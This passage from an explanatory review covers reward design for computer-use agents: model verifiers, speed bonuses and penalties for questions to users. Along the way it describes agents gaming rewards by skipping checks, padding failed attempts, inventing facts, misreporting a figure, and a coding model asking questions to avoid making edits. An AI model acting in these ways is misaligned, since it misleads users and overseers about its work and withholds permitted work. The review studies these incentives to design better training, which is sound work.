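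This method was right on 91.5% of more than 300 recorded attempts, averaged over four judge models. A judge that saw the agent's past actions but no reference averaged 77.6%. The weakest model improved the most, from 64.4% to 90.2%. Most of that gain came from the reference screenshot, since the same model scored 87.3% without the boxes.

Zhang and colleagues also trained an agent on 42 AndroidWorld tasks, using rewards from either their judge or hand-written scripts. The agent's success rate on the full benchmark rose from 26.7% to 30.2% with the judge and to 32.8% with the scripts. The judge therefore produced more than half the improvement that the scripts did, without anyone having to write a check for each task.

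The method assumes that each task has a single correct final screen. It also depends on which elements the model marks. If the reference for the ink cartridge marks only the product name and price on the confirmation page, the confirmation for attempt A will match it even though it includes a subscription. Some results don't appear on the final screen. For example, after an agent deletes a file, there may be nothing left to put a box around.

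### Verifiers that open the software

A model can check whether an order went through the way people usually do, by looking at the account. Cui and colleagues built VAGEN, a verifier that is itself an agent and can operate the software after the attempt ends. It starts with the request, the last screenshot and a summary of what the agent being judged did. The summary leaves out that agent's plans and opinions, so the verifier is less likely to repeat the agent's mistakes.

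If this evidence is conclusive, VAGEN gives its verdict immediately. Otherwise, it looks at earlier screenshots that seem relevant. If the result is still unclear, it can run commands, read files or click through the application. For the ink cartridge, it could open the order list to confirm the purchase and the subscriptions page to look for a new monthly charge.

This works because checking a task is often much easier than doing it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 55.9% of the OSWorld-Verified tasks, but when it verified those attempts, it agreed with human evaluators 92.9% of the time. Its agreement was 84.7% when it judged from the recorded actions and up to 15 screenshots, without access to the software. Removing VAGEN's ability to interact with the software lowered its agreement with the test scripts from 83.1% to 78.5%.

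The better verdicts also improved training. Cui and colleagues trained a small agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, with several verifiers. VAGEN raised its success rate from 22.4% to 34.3%, while the next best verifier raised it to 30.5%.

Letting the verifier operate the software takes time and adds risk. VAGEN takes about 17 steps per verdict, and the software has to stay in its final state until the verifier is done. A verifier that can click can also change the evidence or repeat a purchase. Cui and colleagues found that most checks need only reading, and that VAGEN remained accurate when they barred it from actions that would alter the evidence. Designers could reasonably make that restriction the default.

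### How the Universal Verifier scores an attempt

Rosset and colleagues tried to extract more information from the recording. Their system, the Universal Verifier, judges web tasks without opening the website. It combines a rubric, a careful selection of screenshots and a separate search for side effects.

Better rubrics reportedly accounted for about half of the improvement in the verifier's agreement with people. Early rubrics often included requirements that the user had never mentioned. One request was to find a live music event in Nashville and then look up songs by the performers on Spotify. The rubric also required ticket information and links, so the agent earned 5 points out of 9 and failed. Under a rubric limited to the request, it earned 5 out of 6 and passed.

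Other rubrics took off points for the same mistake several times. In one task, an agent had to find who had the longest surname among the members of two boy bands and report his net worth, but it chose Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick. The improved verifier takes off points for the wrong choice, but not for then looking up Timberlake's net worth, which was a sensible step given that choice.

The process reward leaves out any criteria that turn out not to apply:

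r_proc = (sum of points earned on applicable criteria) ÷ (sum of points available on applicable criteria)

In one task, a user wanted to know the price of a window seat on a direct flight, or to be told if there were no direct flights. The agent earned 2 out of 2 points for running the search, 7 out of 7 for establishing that direct flights existed, and 1 out of 4 for reporting the price, so its process reward was 10 ÷ 13, or about 0.77. If there had been no direct flights, the price criterion would have been excluded from both the points earned and the points available, and the agent would have scored 9 ÷ 9.

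The agent loses no process points for obstacles outside its control, such as a closed business or a CAPTCHA, as long as it reports them clearly. It does lose points for avoidable failures, such as choosing the wrong product, inventing facts or ignoring a useful filter. The outcome reward is still 0 when an obstacle prevents success, so a designer can compare the two scores to tell whether the agent performed badly or an outside obstacle stopped it.

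To find the evidence for scoring the rubric in a long recording, the verifier has a model rate how relevant each screenshot is to each criterion, then keeps the top few for each. In a typical attempt with 47 screenshots and three criteria, it selected 10 screenshots for closer study and made 65 model calls in total. Checking only the last few screenshots could miss a decisive moment in the middle, and a model given all 47 at once could overlook an important detail.

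The verifier scores the rubric first from the agent's text and then with the screenshots. If the two disagree, the screenshots take precedence. This let it catch an agent that reported a 6.2% improvement from a research paper when the page on its screen showed 2.8%.

Finally, a separate pass looks for material changes that the user did not request. The rubric can't list these in advance because an agent can do too many unexpected things. For example, an agent asked to compare delivery times for a car part also put the part in the shopping cart. Such a change almost always reduces the outcome reward to 0, but it takes only some points off the process reward, depending on how serious the change is.

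### How often the Universal Verifier is wrong

Rosset and colleagues compared their Universal Verifier with two earlier model judges, WebVoyager and WebJudge, on two sets of attempts by Fara-7B, a small web agent. In-house experts labelled 140 attempts, and outside annotators from Browserbase labelled another 106. The Universal Verifier used GPT-5.2. The other judges used the older models they were designed for, and then GPT-5.2, to test whether a stronger model would close the gap. The table gives the error rates for the outcome.

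| Verifier and model | False positives, 140 attempts | False negatives, 140 attempts | False positives, 106 attempts | False negatives, 106 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 8% | 31% |

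The stronger model, GPT-5.2, made the older judges much stricter. On the 140 attempts, it cut WebVoyager's false positive rate from 45% to 10%, compared with 1% for the Universal Verifier. But WebVoyager then rejected 44% of the successes, while the Universal Verifier rejected 32%. Rosset and colleagues conclude that their design matters more than the choice of model. The results on the 140 attempts support this, since no other judge using GPT-5.2 had a lower rate of either error. The results on the 106 attempts are less clear, because WebVoyager with GPT-5.2 accepted more failures than the Universal Verifier but rejected fewer successes.

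The figures probably overstate how well the Universal Verifier performs. Its designer repeatedly tested new versions on the 140 attempts, and the experts labelled those attempts using the same principles that guided the design. The 106 attempts come from a different benchmark, but the table uses the labels that the annotators gave after seeing the verifier's verdict and reasoning.

The annotators had also judged these attempts before seeing the verifier's verdict. Against those earlier labels, the verifier's false positive rate was 5%, but its false negative rate was 62%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.39 between the verifier and the annotators, and 0.57 between annotators. The verifier agreed with the annotators about as well as they agreed with each other only on the later labels, where the kappas were 0.58 and 0.53.

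After reading the verifier's reasons, annotators changed 34 of their individual verdicts, 31 of them from success to failure. One annotator said they had given too much credit to attempts that looked methodical. In one case the agent had found a list of maps but never gave it to the user, and in another it had overlooked a cheaper car in its own search results. The verifier helped people notice these real errors, but people may also defer to a detailed explanation, and the experiment cannot show how many of the 31 changes were corrections. Giving some annotators a plausible argument for the wrong verdict would help to separate correction from deference.

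### Lower success rates on familiar benchmarks

Most web benchmarks have their own verifier, which determines the success rates that developers report. Rosset and colleagues rescored attempts from three benchmarks with the Universal Verifier. For the process column, they counted an attempt as successful if it earned at least 80% of the available points.

| Benchmark | Agent | Benchmark's own verifier | Universal Verifier, process | Universal Verifier, outcome |
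|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | Fara-7B | 74.6% | 49.0% | 37.9% |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5 | 90.6% | 79.4% | 71.0% |
| Online-Mind2Web | Fara-7B | 32.2% | 25.8% | 15.8% |
| Online-Mind2Web | GPT-5 | 62.0% | 64.9% | 48.6% |
| WebTailBench | Fara-7B | 39.6% | 39.6% | 23.2% |
| WebTailBench | GPT-5 | 62.5% | 63.5% | 39.9% |

The outcome rate is lower than the benchmark's own figure in every row, and about half as high for Fara-7B on two of the benchmarks. Some of the difference comes from the Universal Verifier rejecting real successes. If its error rates on the 106 labelled attempts also applied to Fara-7B on WebVoyager, an outcome rate of 37.9% would mean a true success rate of about 49%. That is still far below the 74.6% given by the benchmark's verifier.

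The same correction fails for GPT-5. A verifier that rejects 31% of successes and accepts few failures could pass at most 69% of attempts, even if every attempt succeeded. The Universal Verifier passed 71.0% of GPT-5's attempts on WebVoyager, so it must have rejected less than 31% of the successful ones. A verifier's error rates depend on the agent and the tasks, so designers should measure them again whenever either changes, including when training improves the agent.

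### What a reasonable user would accept

The Universal Verifier's outcome reward depends on whether a reasonable user would consider the task done, and that depends on what users will tolerate. For example, an agent asked to book a table through the booking service Resy might book it through OpenTable instead. Rosset and colleagues assume that most users care about the table and would accept either service unless they had said otherwise. They also assume that users forgive small inaccuracies, such as reporting $5.95 as $6, but not invented facts.

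These assumptions had a large effect on the verifier's accuracy. Some of the biggest improvements came from general rules, such as separating minor faults from critical ones. When the researchers let an AI agent revise the verifier's instructions, one change was to ask whether a reasonable user would find the result useful. That change, together with examples of harmless faults, led the verifier to accept more than ten attempts it had wrongly rejected.

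Other designers define completion differently. *CUARewardBench* fails an attempt if the user would have to clean up after it, so its rule considers the user's effort. Sun and colleagues fail an agent that gives a correct answer from memory without checking it in the software, although many users would be satisfied. Each rule is defensible, but an attempt can pass under one and fail under another, so a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing which rule was used.

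Judging outcomes by the standard of a single reasonable user also ignores differences between people and situations. Someone ordering lunch may not care which service the agent uses, while someone with a Resy voucher will care a lot. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study wanted more control when the stakes were higher, which suggests the outcome rule should be stricter for booking a flight than for ordering a pizza.

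An outcome reward of this kind already includes part of the user's experience, so a designer who adds separate terms for that part may count it twice. For example, if an unwanted subscription makes the outcome 0, a separate penalty for it punishes the agent again. But faults that a reasonable user would tolerate don't affect the outcome, so attempts B and C still score the same.

### What it costs to reject good attempts

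A false negative rate near 30% means the verifier gives no reward to about three in ten successful attempts. How much this harms training depends on how often the agent succeeds and whether the verifier's mistakes follow a pattern.

Suppose four of eight attempts succeed and the verifier wrongly rejects one of the successes. The three it accepts have an advantage of +1.29. The rejected success has an advantage of −0.77, the same as the four real failures, so training makes a correct series of actions less likely. If the errors are random, similar attempts will usually earn the reward, and the agent will still improve, but more slowly.

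False negatives do more harm on hard tasks. If only one attempt in eight succeeds and the verifier rejects it, all eight rewards are 0 and the agent learns nothing from the success. With a false negative rate of 30%, the designer needs about 43% more attempts to get the same number of rewarded successes, and on long GUI tasks each attempt may take hundreds of steps.

False positives are usually worse on such tasks, because a single accepted failure in a group of eight failures gets the same large advantage as a rare success. If errors are independent, a false positive rate of 45% means that about 99% of all-failure groups contain at least one rewarded failure. At a rate of 8%, 49% of these groups do, and at 1%, 8% do. A verifier that rejects 30% of successes but accepts hardly any failures may therefore be a good choice, particularly early in training, when most attempts fail. Zhang and colleagues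 found some support for this. The judge without a reference screenshot rejected few successes but accepted many failures. Agents trained with it received high rewards during training but completed fewer tasks afterwards than agents trained with the more accurate judge.

Consistent mistakes in judging are worse than random ones, which average out over many attempts, because the agent learns to adapt to them. One version of the Universal Verifier kept rejecting booking attempts in which the agent had correctly stopped before payment but had not repeated the details in its final message. An agent trained with that version would learn to write longer messages, whether or not users wanted them. The overall error rate does not reveal this pattern. To find it, people have to read a sample of the rejected attempts and look for what the wrongly rejected ones have in common.

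## Rewarding speed and short action sequences

An outcome check scores attempts B and C the same, but a step count distinguishes them because B took 12 steps and C took 20. Training systems already record every action, so adding a bonus for short attempts takes almost no extra work.

### Why designers pay for short attempts

In *MobileGUI-RL*, Shi, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained phone agents with a bonus of this kind. They argue that short attempts cause users less friction and give errors fewer chances to compound. If each step carries a 2% risk of a serious mistake, an agent avoids one about 85% of the time over 8 steps and about 67% of the time over 20. The outcome reward already covers part of this benefit, because an agent that makes a serious mistake usually fails.

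Their other reason is that, under GRPO, the agent learns nothing from a group of attempts that all earn the same reward. If shorter successes earn slightly more, the agent can keep learning from a task even when every attempt succeeds.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) add in *MobileRL* that rewarding short and long attempts equally can make agents slower. A 20-step attempt contributes more terms to the training calculation than an 8-step one, so it has more influence if both have the same advantage. This depends on how the training program takes averages. MobileGUI-RL averages over all the text the agent produced in a group of attempts, which gives long attempts more weight. The GRPO formula in *MobileRL* averages within each attempt first, which should remove most of the effect.

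Some developers don't reward speed. In *Qwen-CUA*, the reward depends only on the final state of the software, so a 90-step success can earn as much as a 10-step one.

### The MobileGUI-RL reward

In MobileGUI-RL, a vision-language model looks at the last few screenshots and decides whether the attempt succeeded. With n for the number of steps, T_max for the step limit and a base reward of 1 for success, the reward R is

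If the attempt succeeded: R = clip(e^(−λn), α_min, α_max)

If the attempt failed: R = −β_max × (1 − n ÷ T_max)

When the agent succeeds, each extra step reduces the reward by a constant proportion set by the decay rate λ. The clip keeps the reward between α_min and α_max. When the agent fails, the penalty is close to its maximum, β_max, if it stops almost immediately, and falls linearly to 0 at the step limit. Shi and colleagues added this penalty because agents that rarely earn a reward often learn to give up on difficult tasks.

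The paper gives no values for λ, β_max or the clip limits, so the following figures are illustrative. They assume a decay rate of 0.02, a maximum penalty of 0.5, a limit of 25 steps, and clip limits wide enough to have no effect. An attempt counts as successful if it passes the order-list check.

| Attempt | Steps | Result | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | cartridge bought, subscription left ticked | 0.852 | +0.73 |
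| B | 12 | cartridge bought, one question | 0.787 | +0.61 |
| C | 20 | cartridge bought, five questions | 0.670 | +0.38 |
| D | 5 | nothing bought, truthful report | −0.4 | −1.72 |

The bonus ranks B above C, as the designer wanted, but it ranks A first, because A saved steps by not asking which printer the user had and not unticking the subscription. Under the plain order-list check, training reinforced all three attempts equally. With the speed bonus, it reinforces A most, despite the unwanted subscription. If the group contained only A, B and C, their advantages would be +1.10, +0.23 and −1.32.

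More generally, a speed bonus rewards the agent for skipping any step whose benefit the verifier does not detect, which makes gaps in the outcome check more harmful. The balance between speed and side effects depends on how the designer combines the scores.

### Better completion, but not necessarily faster agents

Shi and colleagues compared their reward with a plain reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure by training the same models with each. The table gives success rates on AndroidWorld, a benchmark of 116 phone tasks.

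| Model | Before training | Trained with 1 or 0 | Trained with the full reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 22.0% | 23.5% | 30.0% |
| 32 billion parameters | 31.5% | 35.5% | 44.8% |

Most of the improvement from training disappeared with the plain reward. Shi and colleagues attribute the difference to the decay, but the plain reward also removed the penalty for early stopping, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. They report only success rates, which are evidence that the full reward helped agents complete more tasks but not that the agents took fewer steps.

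Xu and colleagues did compare step counts. In MobileRL, a success of n steps earns

R = 1 − α × (n − n_min) ÷ n

where n_min is the length of the shortest success at that task and α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the penalty. Every failure earns 0. With α at 0.5, attempts A, B and C would earn 1, 0.83 and 0.70.

Removing this adjustment lowered the success rate on AndroidWorld from 71.1% to 69.1%, averaged over three runs. When the researchers also stopped reusing successful attempts from earlier in training, removing the adjustment had a larger effect, lowering the rate from 63.6% to 58.5%. Agents trained with the adjustment more often finished in fewer steps, including on tasks that both versions completed. This is better evidence of a speed gain than MobileGUI-RL provides, and it suggests a smaller gain in task completion.

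### The incentive to keep failing

Under the illustrative MobileGUI-RL reward, D earns −0.4 for stopping at step 5 and telling the user the truth, while a failed attempt that runs to step 25 earns 0. The agent can choose to wait, and each wait counts as one step. Twenty waits would therefore raise D's reward to 0 but delay the same message to the user.

Suppose the agent has reached step 5 and can either stop or continue to step 25, where it will succeed with probability p. Stopping earns −0.4. Continuing earns 0.61 for a success and 0 for a failure, so it is at least 0.4 better than stopping, even if the agent is stuck and p is zero.

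A fixed penalty for every step creates the opposite problem. Suppose success earns 1, failure earns 0 and each step loses 0.02. Stopping at step 5 then earns −0.1, while continuing to step 25 earns an average of p − 0.5, where p is the chance of success. The agent does better by giving up whenever p is below 40%. MobileRL avoids both incentives by giving every failure 0, so continuing raises the expected reward if the agent might succeed and makes no difference if it can't.

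As a partial safeguard, MobileGUI-RL (Shi et al.) discards groups in which every attempt fails. Without that rule, attempts in such a group would differ only in length, and training would teach the agent to take more steps before failing. The rule also keeps impossible tasks out of training unless the verifier wrongly marks an attempt as successful.

However, groups with at least one success remain. Suppose one of eight attempts succeeds in 12 steps, six stop at step 5, and one wanders until step 25 and fails. The wandering attempt gets a reward of 0, which is above the mean of about −0.20. Its advantage is +0.51, so training makes it more likely. The agent may then wander on impossible tasks too, since it often cannot tell at step 5 whether a task is impossible or only difficult.

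The length of a failed attempt is also weak evidence of persistence. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) found that a small model's failed attempts were much longer than its successful ones and repeated actions far more often. The model was probably stuck in a loop for many of the extra steps.

### Why a small speed bonus can have a large effect

A designer who worries that the agent will rush might choose a very low decay rate. On easy tasks, this barely changes what the agent learns. The table shows four successful attempts at one task, first with the decay rate of 0.02 and then with 0.002.

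| Steps | Reward, rate 0.02 | Advantage | Reward, rate 0.002 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.852 | +1.35 | 0.984 | +1.34 |
| 9 | 0.835 | +0.44 | 0.982 | +0.45 |
| 10 | 0.819 | −0.46 | 0.980 | −0.45 |
| 11 | 0.803 | −1.33 | 0.978 | −1.34 |

When every attempt succeeds, the rewards differ only because of speed, so a smaller speed bonus shrinks both the differences from the mean and the standard deviation that GRPO divides them by. Training strongly discourages the 11-step attempt, even though it did everything the user asked.

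Speed has less effect when the group includes failures. If four failures that ran to the step limit were added to the same four successes, the successes would all have advantages between +0.94 and +1.06. The gap between the fastest and slowest success would be 0.12, compared with 2.68 in the all-success group. Speed therefore matters much more on easy tasks than on hard ones. As the agent improves, more groups consist entirely of successes, so the influence of speed grows even though the reward is unchanged.

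The extra steps may have been useful. Suppose the agent followed the same route in the 10-step attempt as in the 8-step one, then used two more steps to open the order list and confirm the purchase. The longer attempt has an advantage of −0.46, so training makes that check less likely. The agent may then skip similar checks on harder tasks, where they would reveal that an order had not gone through.

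Limiting the bonus does not solve the problem. *SCOPE* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compares each success with the other successes at the same task and gives shorter ones a larger share of a fixed total bonus. The comparison uses the ratio of step counts, so 10 steps against 20 counts the same as 50 against 100. With a typical setting of the formula, an 8-step attempt scores 11 ÷ 19 against an 11-step one. GRPO would then give the four attempts above advantages of +1.39, +0.40, −0.49 and −1.29, whatever the size of the bonus.

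On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with SCOPE reached 99.2% success, against 85.2% with GRPO, and used 65% fewer interactions. But SCOPE also trains the model to find and correct its own mistakes, so the bonus may explain only part of the reduction in interactions. ALFWorld also doesn't test whether an agent can read a screen.

One direct fix is to subtract the group's mean without dividing by the standard deviation. At a decay rate of 0.02, the advantages would then range from about +0.025 to −0.025, and a rate of 0.002 would make them roughly ten times smaller. The drawback is that this removes the extra weight GRPO gives to rare successes.

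Another option is to stop rewarding speed beyond a certain point, which the upper clip limit in MobileGUI-RL can do. If α_max were 0.78, every success of 12 steps or fewer would earn 0.78. The attempts of 8 to 11 steps would all have an advantage of zero, and A and B would earn the same reward, while C would still earn less. The designer has to choose a reasonable length for each task, but an agent within that length gains nothing by saving another step.

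### Changing the strength of training instead of the reward

*Beyond Success and Failure* (Gu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) keeps the reward at 1 or 0 and varies how strongly training acts on each attempt. Its method, LACL-GUI, builds on REAL, which treats successes and failures as two classes. REAL scores each attempt by how much more likely its actions have become since the last version of the agent. Training raises the scores of successes and lowers those of failures, and it acts most strongly on successes with low scores.

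LACL-GUI adds 0.03 to the score of a successful attempt for each step it is longer than average and subtracts 0.03 for each step it is shorter. At the start of an update, an 8-step success therefore gets a push about 9% stronger than an 11-step success. Unlike GRPO with a speed bonus, the method still makes the 11-step attempt more likely. The difference also shrinks with the setting, as a designer would expect, so a value of 0.003 would reduce it from 9% to less than 1%.

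For failures, the method compares the screenshots with those of the shortest known success and finds where the two attempts diverge. The more steps follow that point, the more strongly it discourages the failure. If D and a 25-step failure both went wrong after step 3, the longer one would be discouraged about 80% more strongly. MobileGUI-RL does the opposite and favours long failures. However, the shortest success is a questionable model of good behaviour. In the cartridge example it would be A, so an attempt that unticked the subscription box and later failed would count as having gone wrong when it unticked the box.

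Gu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 222 desktop tasks from OSWorld. It completed 50.0% of them, compared with 47.3% for REAL and 47.2% for GRPO. They used the same tasks for training and evaluation and reported results for the best version of each model, so these figures do not measure how well the models would handle new tasks.

The step counts, which cover tasks on which all the compared models had the same outcome, are more informative.

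| Model | Average steps, successes |
|---|---|
| Before training | 19.84 |
| REAL, no length preference | 9.13 |
| LACL-GUI | 8.19 |

Training on success alone removed more than ten steps, and the preference for short attempts removed about one more. Failed attempts also fell from 29.87 steps with REAL to 26.72 with LACL-GUI. A designer should measure how fast the agent becomes without a speed bonus before deciding to add one.

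LACL-GUI discards groups in which every attempt succeeds. This prevents the rushing that GRPO can cause on easy tasks, but an agent that completes a task slowly every time is not trained to do it faster.

### Shorter reasoning

Many agents write out their reasoning before each action, so one that writes 500 words before every click can be slow even if it clicks only eight times. Some designers therefore reward shorter reasoning.

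Lu, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *UI-R1*, trained small models to carry out single instructions, such as clicking a named icon. For their efficient version, UI-R1-E, they set a length budget for each question, measured in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The budget is

budget = p × (average length of correct answers) + (1 − p) × (maximum length)

where p is the share of answers that were correct. Easy questions get a small budget and hard ones a large budget. A correct answer earns a bonus of 0.75 at half the budget, 0.5 at the full budget and 0.1 at twice the budget. A wrong answer loses 0.55 at half the budget and 0.1 at the full budget or beyond. The penalty discourages hasty mistakes, much as MobileGUI-RL discourages early stopping, but the agent gains nothing by writing past the budget.

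A later stage of training removed the explicit reasoning. On ScreenSpot, a test of finding the right place to click, the average response fell from 469 tokens to 114, while accuracy rose from 83.3% to 89.2%. The comparison favors the shorter responses because Lu and colleagues trained the efficient version on about 2,000 examples and the original on 136. The test also involves single clicks, where planning helps little.

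Lian, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *UI-AGILE*, found that models without reasoning were slightly better at locating a target but significantly worse at choosing what to do next. The researchers therefore reward a moderate length of reasoning when the model is learning to locate targets, and set no limit when it is learning other actions. The model earns the full bonus if the length of its reasoning is within an ideal range, less if it is outside, and nothing if it clicks in the wrong place. Training with unrestricted reasoning took 1.7 times as long and made the model no better at choosing actions.

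The ideal range has the same advantage as a cap on the speed bonus, because two correct answers within it earn equal rewards. Rewarding the shortest reasoning on every step could make each click a second faster but remove the planning that prevents a wrong purchase.

### Measuring time instead of steps

The number of steps doesn't show how long a user waits, because steps can take very different amounts of time. In MobileGUI-RL, waiting for one second and waiting for thirty both count as one step. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* cut delays by up to 45.8% by using a small model for routine steps and a large one only when the system detected signs of trouble. The system completed about as many tasks as one that always used the large model. A reward based on steps would give no credit for the time saved. If a question to the user counts as a step, it counts the same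 as a click, however long the user takes to answer.

Measured time includes delays that the agent did not cause. Hu and colleagues note in their survey of GUI agents that page loading and network speed vary. The load on the computers that run the training also varies. Suppose four identical attempts take 40, 41, 42 and 43 seconds because of differences in server load. With a speed bonus based on time, GRPO would give them advantages of about +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, so the agent would get strong feedback on something it could not control.

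A more stable measure would assign a standard time to each kind of action, add a fixed time for each token of reasoning, and count the full length of any wait the agent chose. Two identical attempts would then earn the same reward. The designer could occasionally check these standard times against real delays without using the real delays in training.

### Whether an agent's effort tracks a person's

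Each of these measures describes the agent's effort. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, tested how closely an agent's effort corresponds to a person's when both do the same work. Six experienced programmers and an AI agent each attempted 84 tasks in 15 keyboard-operated programs that run in a text terminal.

The researchers ranked the tasks by how much effort they took, once for the people and once for the agent, then compared the rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

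| Human measure | Agent measure | Rank correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keystrokes | Keystrokes | 0.77 | 0.46 to 0.88 |
| Time to finish | Reasoning tokens | 0.62 | 0.20 to 0.75 |
| Success rate | Success rate | 0.35 | −0.03 to 0.57 |

Tasks that took people many keystrokes generally took the agent many too, partly because some tasks require more typing. Without the keys that type characters, the correlation between the two keystroke counts fell to 0.48. But navigation keys made up only 14% of the agent's keystrokes, compared with 42% of people's, and the agent hardly ever deleted anything.

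The design of the software also affected how many keystrokes and reasoning tokens the agent used. In one task, the agent had to add a line to a card in two versions of a program, and it succeeded every time in both. In the version that confirmed the change and named the file, it used an average of 14 keystrokes and 1,500 tokens. In the version without a confirmation, it used about 46 keystrokes and 61,400 tokens. When a designer compares speeds across different programs, the differences may reflect the programs more than the agent.

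The study's main limitation for reward design is that its human participants did the tasks themselves. Their effort roughly indicates how much work an agent could save, but a person who delegates a task spends effort on other things, such as answering questions and checking the result. The researchers did not measure satisfaction or confusion. The correlations also compare different tasks, whereas GRPO compares attempts at the same task. The correlations could help a designer decide how many steps to allow for each task before the speed bonus starts to fall, but they provide no evidence that a user is better off when the agent takes 8 steps instead of 11.

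## Charging for questions put to the user

A designer can penalize questions separately instead of counting each one as another step, but a penalty that is too high or too low causes problems.

If the penalty for asking is too high, the agent guesses. *MobileWorld* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a set of test tasks for phone agents, gives an example of a wrong guess. A user asked for the driving distance to Tianjin "from my hometown", and the agent typed in Shanghai without asking and reported the wrong distance.

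If the reward doesn't penalize questions, the agent asks needless ones, because an answer might raise its chance of success and asking can't lower its reward. Attempt C, for example, loses no reward by asking five questions. An agent can also ask questions to avoid risk, as Cursor found when its coding model began asking them instead of making edits.

### When a question is worth asking

A question is worth asking when the expected benefit of the answer outweighs the burden of being asked. In interface research, this rule comes from *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999), which describes LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft's Outlook email program. When the user opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule a meeting. It could then open the calendar and fill in an appointment, ask the user first, or do nothing.

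Horvitz gives each option two utilities between 0 and 1, one for the case where the user wants the help and one for the case where they don't. If p is the probability that they want it, the expected utility of an option is

p × (utility if wanted) + (1 − p) × (utility if unwanted)

and LookOut picks the option with the highest result. The paper gives no numbers, so the ones below are illustrative.

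| Option | Utility if wanted | Utility if unwanted | Best when p is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 1 | below 36% |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.6 | 36% to 86% |
| Act | 1 | 0 | above 86% |

Asking is usually a little worse than acting correctly and much better than acting wrongly, so it is the better choice when the assistant is unsure. The thresholds depend on the situation. For example, unwanted help does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, so the assistant should be more certain before it acts. LookOut let users set the utilities or the thresholds themselves.

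A GUI agent already has a task, so its choice is more often between asking and guessing. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, a question pays when

(chance of success after asking) − (chance of success with a guess) > cost of the question

The designer does not have to program this comparison into the agent. If the reward is the task outcome minus a charge for each question, asking earns more on average whenever the inequality holds.

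### Putting a price on a question

*Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) proposes a penalty that depends on the question. It counts every optional request for the user's input after the first instruction, whether for a missing detail, a confirmation or a response to a suggestion. Exchanges that the service's rules require, such as checking a customer's identity, carry no penalty.

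A language model judges each question in two respects. The first is reading effort, the work of understanding the question and deciding how to reply. The model considers whether the purpose is clear, whether the agent asks one thing at a time, how hard the question is to answer, whether any requested action is concrete, and whether the wording is concise. It then gives an overall readability score, r, from 0 to 20.

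The second is question value, v, from 0 to 10, which estimates how useful the answer will be. It is high only if the answer is missing from the conversation, the agent can't look it up, the task needs it, and the user can supply it. The judge receives the conversation up to and including the question, but not the reply or the outcome, so a sensible question keeps its score even if the answer doesn't help.

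The attention cost, A, of a whole session is the sum over its questions:

A = Σ [1 + (1 − r ÷ 20) + (1 − v ÷ 10)]

The formula allows different weights on the last two terms, but Zhang and colleagues set both to 1, so each question incurs a penalty of between 1 and 3 units. A question with a readability of 16 and a value of 8 incurs a penalty of 1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.4 units, close to the average in their experiments.

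They then combine the attention cost with the task reward, R, in a utility:

U = R − λA

Here λ is the amount of reward that a user would give up to avoid one unit of cost. The paper illustrates the formula with λ = 0.03, a convenient value that the researchers chose after running the evaluation. It does not measure how much users value their attention.

### The ink cartridge at 0.03 per unit

Suppose the question in attempt B, "Which printer?", counts as 1.2 units. At 0.03 per unit, the charge is 0.036, so asking increases the expected reward if it raises the chance of success by more than 3.6 percentage points.

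If the agent has no idea which of the two printers the user means, a guess succeeds half the time and earns 0.5 on average. Asking earns 0.964, assuming the agent then buys the right cartridge. Guessing would be better only if the charge rose above about 0.42 per unit. If the order history instead made the agent 97% sure, asking would not be worthwhile, because it could add at most 0.03 to the expected reward, less than the 0.036 charged for the question.

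The other four questions in attempt C have no value because the user had already answered them. If they are as easy to read as the first, each adds a charge of 2.1 units, which brings C's total to 9.6. The table shows the plain order-list check with these charges applied.

| Attempt | Questions | Attention cost | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 1 | +0.82 |
| B | 1 | 1.2 | 0.964 | +0.73 |
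| C | 5 | 9.6 | 0.712 | +0.11 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.66 |

The penalty for questions separates B from C by much more than the step count did. A still ranks first because it made a lucky guess. But wrong guesses score 0, so training over many groups should favour asking.

GRPO can teach the agent to guess even when this calculation favors asking, for the same reason that it exaggerates small speed bonuses. Suppose the agent guesses the right printer nine times in ten. Asking raises the chance of success from 90% to 100%, which adds 0.1 to the expected reward, more than the 0.036 charge, so the agent should ask. Suppose also that in each group of four attempts, two ask and two guess. Both guesses are right in 81% of groups. In those groups the rewards differ only by the charge, which GRPO scales up to an advantage of −1 for asking and +1 for guessing. Asking gets an advantage of +0.55 when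 one guess is wrong and +1 when both are. Averaged over all groups, the advantage of asking is about −0.70, so training teaches the agent to guess.

As with speed bonuses, the fix is to remove the division by the standard deviation. The average advantage of asking is then +0.032, which has the right sign.

The choice of training tasks also affects whether the agent learns to ask. All the attempts in a group share the same correct printer. If the correct printer is usually first in the list across tasks, the agent can learn to pick the first one and never ask. Designers should vary the hidden answer across tasks so that no fixed guess is usually right.

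### What happened when models had a limit on questions

Zhang and colleagues tested eight models on customer service for retail, airlines, telecoms and online shopping. A language model played the customer, started with a vague request, and gave details only when asked. The researchers compared unlimited asking with an interruption budget, a cap on optional questions per session. Once the budget ran out, the system refused further questions and told the agent to proceed with reasonable defaults.

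| Budget | Cut in attention cost | Task reward kept | Gain from asking kept |
|---|---|---|---|
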